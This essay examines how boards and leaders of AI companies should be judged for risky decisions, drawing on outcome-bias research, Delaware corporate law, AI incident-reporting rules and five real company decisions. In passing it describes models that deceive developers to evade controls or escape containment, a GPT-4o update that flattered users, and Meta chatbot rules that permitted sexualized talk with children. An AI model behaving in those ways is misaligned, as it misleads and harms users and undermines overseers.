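The inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX identified the most decisions. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Staff of the Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records and published their final report in 2020. They criticized Boeing for relying on one sensor, leaving the software out of pilots' manuals and resisting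 simulator training. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

The committee's staff also named programme managers. The chief project engineer had approved a redesign of the software, but he told the staff he hadn't known that the software depended on one sensor. His approval may have been a misjudgment, but the failure to inform him is closer to what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy. The staff paid much less attention to Boeing's directors, whom shareholders sued separately. The staff also used the phrase "culture of concealment", but they included dated decisions and internal messages that let readers judge whether it was fair.

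After the first crash, officials at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. This decision is the closest in these inquiries to the hypothetical AI board's, because the officials had a numerical estimate of the risk and accepted it. They may have thought the danger was small over the few months they expected the fix to take. A reviewer would need to know how they calculated the risk for those months and whether they considered grounding the aircraft in the meantime.

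### Judging a decision after the disaster

These inquiries took place because people had died. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, who studied how people judge decisions, observed that commissions of inquiry do not usually examine policy decisions that turn out well. This makes it hard for investigators to judge leaders fairly, since they know an outcome that the leaders did not know when they decided.

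In an experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused pain and had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version of the story, and the man died in another.

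The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 meaning that the decision and its opposite were equally good. The physician received an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information each time. In both versions, the operation offered the man an average of 13.8 more years (92% of 15) if survivors live to 70, compared with 10 without it.

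Students rated pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome. They rated the successful decision higher in 44% of pairs and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%. They gave both the same rating in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated an earlier answer.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided that problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. The effect was larger than in the original study (0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53). It also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count, so an investigator who sincerely promises to ignore the outcome may still be influenced by it.

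Baron and Hershey distinguish this outcome bias from hindsight bias, in which knowing what happened makes people think it was more predictable than it was. Suppose the AI board releases its model and a catastrophe follows. An investigator shows hindsight bias if the deaths alone convince him that any sensible director would have put the risk at 30%. He shows outcome bias if he accepts that 5% was the best available estimate but judges the vote worse because people died. The two can occur together.

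When investigators don't know what the leaders knew, they can fairly treat a disaster as evidence that there were warnings. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the company's tests supported a risk of 5% or of 25%. The disaster should raise her confidence in the higher figure from 50% to about 83%, because it was five times as likely under that figure. But if she then obtains the tests and they clearly support 5%, the disaster adds nothing to her assessment of what the directors should have believed.

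Baron and Hershey add that an outcome is no evidence of how much the decision-maker valued each possible result. We can't tell from a catastrophe whether the directors feared a rival or wanted a profit, so it is even weaker evidence of an ethical misjudgment than of a strategic one. They also accept that there can be good reasons to punish people more severely for worse consequences. A court might do this to deter others, but the heavier sentence would not prove that the decision was more foolish.

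### Records made before the outcome

The most useful record would be one the board completed before it voted. It would contain the probability of catastrophe that each director accepted, the range each considered plausible, and the evidence for both. If the directors cited a rival's plans as a reason to release their model, they would also write down how likely they thought the rival was to release its own and why they expected their release to prevent that. An investigator could then check each belief against the information available when the board voted.

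Directors would also need to record their reasons separately, because people who vote the same way may have different motives. The record should include objections and the alternatives the board rejected, such as a delay or a limited release. In the *Columbia* case, investigators could reconstruct the abandoned request for images from emails and meeting records. If the engineers had raised their concerns only in conversation, investigators might have reported a general problem with culture without identifying the decision.

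Directors who know an investigator may read the minutes will write them with that reader in mind, or have the important discussion elsewhere. Minutes are therefore more convincing when they match messages, budgets and test results from the same period. Keeping a dated copy outside the company would at least prevent anyone from revising the 5% afterwards.

Another safeguard is to send the board's papers to a reviewer outside the company on the day of the vote and have them judge the decision before the outcome can influence them. This would also cover decisions that accident investigators never see. If twenty boards each accept a 5% risk of catastrophe, on average nineteen will avoid one. Their reasoning may be just as poor as that of the board that doesn't, but accident investigators would have no reason to read their minutes.

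## How laws and ratings separate failed oversight from poor judgment

Courts already review the decisions of company boards, usually after something has gone wrong. In the United States, they examine whether directors informed themselves and whether warnings could reach them, but mostly refuse to consider whether a decision was wise. Company law therefore separates failed oversight from poor judgment more openly than the taxonomies of AI risk do, and judges have explained why. AI laws and company ratings contain a similar division, with less explanation.

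### The business judgment rule

Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe to shareholders. Those courts start from the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision would benefit the company. A shareholder who sues has to rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal stake in the outcome or barely informed themselves. If the shareholder fails, the court will almost never consider whether the decision was good.

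Directors can lose this protection by hurrying. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, were grossly negligent when they approved its sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The price was well above the shares' market value, so the sale may have been a good one, but the directors had not done enough to find out. A year later Delaware's legislature allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, and most large companies have done so. Directors now pay damages mainly for disloyalty or bad faith.

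### Directors who were never told

In *Caremark* (1996), the complaint was that directors had failed to notice a problem, so the court had no decision to review. Employees of Caremark, a healthcare company, had allegedly made illegal payments to doctors, and the company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. William Allen, the judge, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to such problems.

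He was much more lenient about directors' decisions. A court might think a decision wrong to a degree "extending through 'stupid' to 'egregious' or 'irrational'", he wrote, but it had no ground for holding the directors liable if they had used a rational process or made a good-faith effort to serve the company.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the oversight duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they never try to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either counts as bad faith, so a company can't exempt its directors from damages. In 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty to executives, in a case against the former head of human resources at McDonald's.

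In *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009), shareholders asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to apply the oversight duty to bad investments. Citigroup had lost billions on risky mortgages, and the shareholders claimed its directors had ignored obvious warning signs. The judge, William Chandler, dismissed all but one claim. Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) quotes his conclusion that the shareholders were suing over decisions that "in hindsight, turned out poorly". The surviving claim concerned a $68 million severance package for the departing chief executive. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) observes that the court recognized for the first time a duty to oversee business risk but made it extraordinarily difficult to enforce.

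Shareholders have done better in safety cases. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular procedure for hearing about it, even though managers had received warnings. Blue Bell replied that it had complied with food regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that compliance did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring safety, and it let the case proceed.

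In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed similar claims against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX to proceed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board had no regular way of hearing about safety problems, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Both lawsuits were settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

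The hypothetical AI board that accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe would do well under these rulings because its directors received the test results, discussed the danger and made a decision. A board that released the same model without asking about safety would be in more legal trouble, although it exposed people to the same risk. *Marchand* and the Boeing case give directors a much stronger reason to find out about a danger than to respond to it well.

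The directors' motive might not matter either. The business judgment rule protects a board that wants a profit about as well as one that fears a worse rival, because the board seeking profit is at least trying to benefit its shareholders. It would lose that protection if it knowingly broke the law to make money, because Delaware courts treat that as bad faith. The rule resembles the compliance test in that it mostly protects harmful decisions that break no rules.

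The courts haven't faced a case quite like the board's. While Citigroup's directors risked the bank's money, a judge might refuse to call a 5% chance of killing millions of people an ordinary business risk. But neither *Marchand* nor the Boeing case concerned directors who had studied a lethal danger and openly accepted it, so it isn't clear that a shareholder who sued the board would win.

### Why courts leave judgment alone

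The main reason is that shareholders want companies to take risks. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's (2009) summary of *Citigroup*, the court thought liability for a "wrong" business decision would cripple directors. An investor can spread money across many companies and lose little if one fails. A director who had to pay personally for a huge loss but received little of any gain would turn down gambles that most shareholders would want to take.

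Judges also know how the decision turned out, which exposes them to the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. They can reduce the bias by asking whether the directors read the evidence and had a conflict of interest, because the answers depend less on the outcome. This doesn't remove the bias entirely, since judges may remember a process as worse when it ended in disaster.

American law protects officials in a similar way. People can sue the federal government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine claimed that officials had licensed it without receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. If the officials had received all the data and then chosen, within their discretion,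 to accept too much risk, the family would probably have had no case.

These reasons are fairly convincing when the people who bear the risk chose to invest in the company, but less so when other people bear it. Open Casebook's *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* says that boards took what now looks like excessive risk before 2008 and "helped push the entire economy to the brink of collapse". Many people who lost jobs in that crisis had not bought bank shares and could not have protected themselves by diversifying.

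The difference could be enormous in AI. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can release a model with a 95% chance of adding $40 billion to its value. The model also has a 5% chance of destroying the company and doing another $10 trillion of damage that nobody can make the company pay for. Directors who served only their shareholders would release it, because the shareholders gain $13 billion on average (95% of $40 billion minus 5% of $500 billion), while everyone else loses an average of $500 billion, ignoring any benefit to the model's users.

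Delaware law partly addresses this. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue if directors get the balance wrong, and they must own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million of stock in a listed company if that is less. Directors who make an informed choice without a conflict of interest are protected much as they would be under the business judgment rule. The conditions that Delaware's attorney general set for OpenAI are stricter because they require directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety issues.

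Outsiders can instead sue the company for negligence. A jury may then consider whether the release itself was reasonable, and obeying the regulations is usually not a complete defence. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants this liability to continue even for companies that comply with new federal safety rules. Negligence liability is a better check on judgment than anything in Delaware's company law, but it normally comes after the harm, and the company usually pays rather than its directors. A company with only $500 billion that might owe $10 trillion also has no financial reason to worry about the other $9.5 trillion.

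### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under all three, developers are expected to report certain incidents to the authorities.

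| Rules | What triggers a report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
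| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must help with a biological or similar weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some incident categories to cases that "actually result in harm". They also excluded risks from lawful activity of the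 federal government, so the definition doesn't cover an official's reckless but lawful use of a model.

The board's vote would be informed, documented and possibly reckless, but it would not trigger a report under any of these rules, which cover injuries, thefts, breakdowns and misbehaving models. The company would have to report only if the catastrophe happened, and even then it might describe the model in detail without mentioning the vote.

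California does require the company to disclose some of what the board knew. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The 5% estimate should therefore appear in some form, although the company can remove details to protect trade secrets or security. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The board would break the law by hiding the estimate, but might not if it published the estimate and released the model anyway.

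### Rules that come closer to the decision

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have regulated the decision to deploy, forbidding a large developer to release a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have considered whether 5% was too high and whether fear of a rival was a good enough excuse. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

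The EU code is now the most relevant to a board. Companies that sign it promise to continue with a model only if they determine that its systemic (large-scale) risks are acceptable. They write their own criteria but must include a safety margin. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report similar to the record an accident investigator would want. It explains why the risks are acceptable, when that reasoning would stop being valid, and how the company decided to go ahead.

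The hypothetical board could still define 5% as acceptable, but it would have to defend that figure to an outside authority. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer or make it restrict or withdraw a model. Much depends on whether officials are willing to question the criteria or only check that the company met them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

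Signatories must also divide responsibility for systemic risk among a board or committee that oversees it, managers who own it, and staff who monitor it or check the others' work. This makes it easier to find out who approved a release. Under the code's provisions on risk culture, companies should let staff challenge decisions and avoid incentives that encourage excessive risk-taking, which could include bonuses tied to a release date. These measures could improve a decision, but a board that allowed every challenge and received no bonuses could still approve the release.

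Whistleblower protection depends less on whether anyone broke a rule. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can tell the attorney general even if the release is legal. A safety researcher who had seen the 5% estimate would have protection, but an assistant who had only typed the minutes might not. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, but complaints about a unanimous board decision would go mostly to the people who made it.

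Illinois requires audits under SB 315. An auditor can catch skipped tests, missing records and unsupported claims. If the auditor only compares a company's conduct with its published safety framework, the board's decision will pass, because the company did everything the framework required. An auditor who also had to judge whether the framework allowed too much risk would be more useful here, but companies would probably object that the auditor was setting their strategy.

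### A court order to stop a model

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

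Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who follows AI safety, describes further obstacles. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve the case personally and prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks it's unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would satisfy the draft's requirement that a danger be "present or impending".

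The same problem would arise with the board's 5% figure. "Imminent" usually describes how soon harm will come, while a percentage describes how likely it is. A 5% risk can begin on the day of the release, but a judge might reasonably think that harm with only a 5% chance of happening isn't imminent. If so, the government could stop only leaders who were nearly certain to cause a disaster, and very few leaders would knowingly cause one.

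Even so, the draft would allow more review of a decision than Delaware's company law does. Before anyone was hurt, a judge would consider whether the model was too dangerous to use, without having to defer to the company's directors or the regulator. However, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft instructed the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, but not the harm it would prevent. His comments appear in the blogger thezvi's roundup, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

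The critics also objected to the draft's limits on state law. The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It also lists a state's power to halt a dangerous model, including by "judicial decree", but Wiblin notes that this clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law. As written, states would therefore keep that power, although he doubts that this was the intention. The blogger thezvi mentions in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have already asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

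The same post reprints a reply by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used", but wanted courts to guard against abuse of that power. His worry has some basis, since CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Cimino pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use as well as its public release, and would require companies to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. He said Anthropic would revise the language on state law and reconsider the thresholds.

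Amodei went further on November 30. InfoCom reports that his proposals included a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards haven't improved to match. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. These limits would take some decisions away from directors. A board could no longer argue that a rival would do worse, because the rule would apply whatever the board believed, and ideally to the rival too. But somebody would have to choose the limits, and officials can also misjudge risks.

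None of this was law by the end of November. The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The state definitions of an incident will continue to apply unless Congress acts or a court strikes them down.

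### Promises and grades

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee as the accord's main elements. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

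The committee resembles what shareholders said was missing at Blue Bell and Boeing, since it gives some directors the job of hearing about danger. Internal controls help prevent lapses, and an auditor can check that the controls work. The hypothetical company could have all three and still release its model at a 5% risk. The committee would then help only if its members disagreed with the rest of the board and had the power to stop the release, which OpenAI's safety committee has. Amodei welcomed the accord but wants binding rules, because one company that backs out of its promises could endanger the public.

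The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The descriptions in the right-hand column follow the institute's 2025 indicators.

| Domain | Indicators | Range of grades | What the domain mainly scores |
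|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ to F | Tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review of them |
| Current harms | 9 | B- to F | How safely released models behave |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- to F | Written policies for identifying and managing severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ to F | Plans for controlling very advanced AI, internal safeguards and safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B to F | Legal structure, whistleblowing policies and treatment of people who speak up |
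| Information sharing | 10 | B+ to D- | Disclosure, cooperation with governments and positions on regulation |

Most of these indicators score procedures, documents or the behaviour of models. A few score leaders' choices, such as how a company has treated whistleblowers and whether it has supported or opposed safety laws. The plan for controlling advanced AI is also partly a decision, because leaders have to choose a strategy and defend it. None of the domains is designed to grade a particular vote to release a model, or the level of risk that the directors accepted.

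The seven outside reviewers could still lower a company's grade for a reckless release if they knew about it. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says they relied mainly on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, along with a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. A private vote is unlikely to show up in any of these. The hypothetical company could do well in several domains because of its complete tests and careful records. If it published its 5% estimate before the release, it might also earn a better grade for information sharing.

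## Five decisions at AI companies and how they were classified

The board that accepts a 5% risk is invented, so we can say exactly what its directors knew and wanted. At real companies, the account of a failure often comes from the people responsible or from someone who lost an argument with them. This affected how the five decisions below, made between 2023 and 2026, were classified.

### OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman

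On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as its chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

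OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting his reinstatement, and on November 21 the company agreed to rehire him.

A committee of the new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary but not the report itself, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

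WilmerHale's findings, as OpenAI summarized them, partly favour the old board. The directors acted within their broad discretion, and their public statement accurately gave their reasons. They had lost trust in Altman, and the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. But they acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They thought removing him would ease management problems and did not expect it to destabilize the company. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether it could have justified removal.

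What Altman did is still disputed. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner said that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not on a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected this and told the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports similar allegations from memos that Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others compiled at OpenAI. WilmerHale's published findings don't settle these allegations.

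Sutskever's own testimony suggests that he checked too little. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified in October 2025 that most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had repeated a claim that Brockman was "essentially fired" from an earlier job, and he hadn't checked it with Brockman because "It didn't occur to me". He didn't know whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed releases. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed that review, but his information was second-hand. He called the process "rushed" and said the board of directors was inexperienced.

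According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarizes an article in *The Atlantic*, the directors had already discovered that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols. If that is right, "breakdown in trust" is an incomplete description, because directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews have a safety problem as well as a personal one.

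The board had the authority to dismiss Altman, so the compliance test points to a failure of judgment. The directors badly misjudged how employees and executives would react, and that was a strategic error whether or not the directors were right about Altman. One could still argue that there was a procedural lapse, because boards of comparable companies usually investigate before dismissing a chief executive. A full inquiry would have either produced better evidence against Altman or found none, but it might not have warned the directors that the staff would side with him.

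There was also a disagreement about values. According to Sutskever, Toner told the executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Sutskever thought this could be true in extreme circumstances, but he was certain it was not true in these. More documents about Altman's conduct would not have settled what the directors owed to humanity and what they owed to the company.

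The new board adopted governance guidelines, a stronger policy on conflicts of interest, an anonymous hotline and additional committees. These should help directors hear complaints and handle them properly, but would help less with predicting the consequences of acting on one. The episode also shows the limits of giving a board a veto, since these directors could remove the chief executive but lost control of the result within days.

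### OpenAI releases a flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company completed the release on Friday, April 25, realized by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

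The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought it felt "slightly off". OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its launch process included no specific test for it. It had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of some testers' impressions. It released the update, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". OpenAI used "we" throughout its account and didn't identify who decided.

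OpenAI also writes that it "didn't catch this before launch", which is only partly consistent with the rest of its account. The testers hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style, so the company didn't know exactly what was wrong, but it did know that something might be wrong. The word "missed" in the title describes the lack of a test better than it describes the decision to launch.

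The good results were also weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a flattering model should do well in a trial that measures what users like. The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating, so the trial partly measured how well the model did what it was trained to do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious flattery problem was 20% before any testing. If a flattering model would please trial users 90% of the time and a balanced one 70% of the time, the users' approval should have raised that chance to about 24%. If testers would feel uneasy about 60% of flattering models and 15% of balanced ones, and the two kinds of evidence are independent, the testers' unease should then have raised it to about 56%. Under these assumptions, the users' approval was no reason to discount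 the testers' unease.

OpenAI presents the choice as releasing the update or withholding it. It could also have given the testers another week to work out what bothered them.

OpenAI's account doesn't show anyone breaking a rule of the launch process. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, did discourage sycophancy, so a critic could say the release violated it. But the people who approved the launch could have applied that rule only if they had recognized the behaviour. The decision looks mostly like a strategic misjudgment, made easier by a missing safeguard.

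The company added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block releases over qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good. The tests mainly guard against a repeat of this problem, while the promise is more useful against unfamiliar ones, provided that someone is willing to block a release the product team wants because it feels wrong.

Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, compares OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug". The account is detailed enough to deserve the praise, but an outage postmortem is usually a search for something that broke, whereas here people weighed conflicting evidence and made a choice. OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is closer to describing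 an error of judgment, although it concerns the training more than the launch.

### Meta approves rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, generate false medical information and, despite a ban on hate speech, argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

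Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had no comment on the passage about race.

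The text of the rules is therefore not in dispute, but the claim about who approved them comes from the document itself, and we don't know how closely those people read it. Senator Edward Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* draws a harsher conclusion, citing the episode as evidence that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety". Markey had already written to warn Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the company's chatbots in September 2023, which makes his accusation more plausible but doesn't prove what the people who approved the rules believed.

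"Erroneous" suggests a slip, but the document set a limit on how chatbots could describe children under 13, so its writers had apparently thought about what to allow. If several departments read and approved those passages, they made a decision, whereas approving 200 pages without reading them properly would be a serious procedural lapse.

The compliance test gives no clear answer because Meta's rules contradicted each other. A contractor who followed the standards would have produced behaviour that, according to Stone, other policies prohibited. An investigator would have to find out which rules people used. If they used the standards, everyone could have complied and the chatbots would still have behaved as the standards allowed.

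In that case the misjudgment was mainly ethical. The approvers didn't need a better forecast to see that children might be affected, since the passages were explicitly about children. It is hard to think of a good reason to permit this content. The standards did say that they didn't necessarily describe ideal or even preferable output, and a company can have good reasons to permit things it dislikes, such as to avoid suppressing harmless conversations, but none that would clearly apply here. Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. Meta's chatbots would be producing it, which makes the company's responsibility more direct.

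It is also unclear who in this case fits the definition of a leader. A chief ethicist probably has enough authority to count, but some of the other approvers may not. Reuters' account doesn't establish whether Zuckerberg or the board knew about the passages, so attributing the decision to them on this evidence alone would be unfair.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

In the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their dangers. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps,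 which set goals for the company's safety work, and on published Risk Reports.

Anthropic announced the change, so it was revising a promise rather than secretly breaking one. The previous version of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust that appoints most of the directors.

The company's main argument resembles the hypothetical board's argument about its rival. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly.

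Anthropic had practical reasons too. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. One company might be unable to achieve some of the old policy's strongest safeguards alone, especially protection against theft by the states with the most resources, so a promise to stop until those safeguards existed could have meant stopping indefinitely.

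Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Time* that the change was understandable, but took it as a sign that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The gradual change he describes is close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance. The proposed reports will help only if somebody compares each one with those from several years before.

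A stronger objection is that an exception for close competition removes the promise's limit on Anthropic's leaders when they are under the most pressure. Anthropic made the promise before it knew which model would be dangerous or how close its rivals would be, in order to restrict what its leaders could do under that pressure. Suppose the company finds a model too dangerous to continue with, and its nearest rival is one month behind. The old promise would have required a pause because of the danger alone, but under the new one the result also depends on the rival's progress, which does not affect how dangerous Anthropic's model is.

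Anthropic could reply that the danger to the world depends on both companies, and that its pause would achieve little if the rival caught up. Whether this is right depends on forecasts about the rival, as in the hypothetical board's case. Unlike the board, Anthropic has built its forecast into the policy instead of making it for one release.

The compliance test is almost useless here because a company that changes a rule before the rule stops it will always comply. The decision to change the rule has to be judged separately. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing revisions with outside events, but that doesn't settle whether this change was drift or learning. Anthropic cited its competitors, which suggests drift, and also what it had found out about the limits of its tests and safeguards, which suggests learning.

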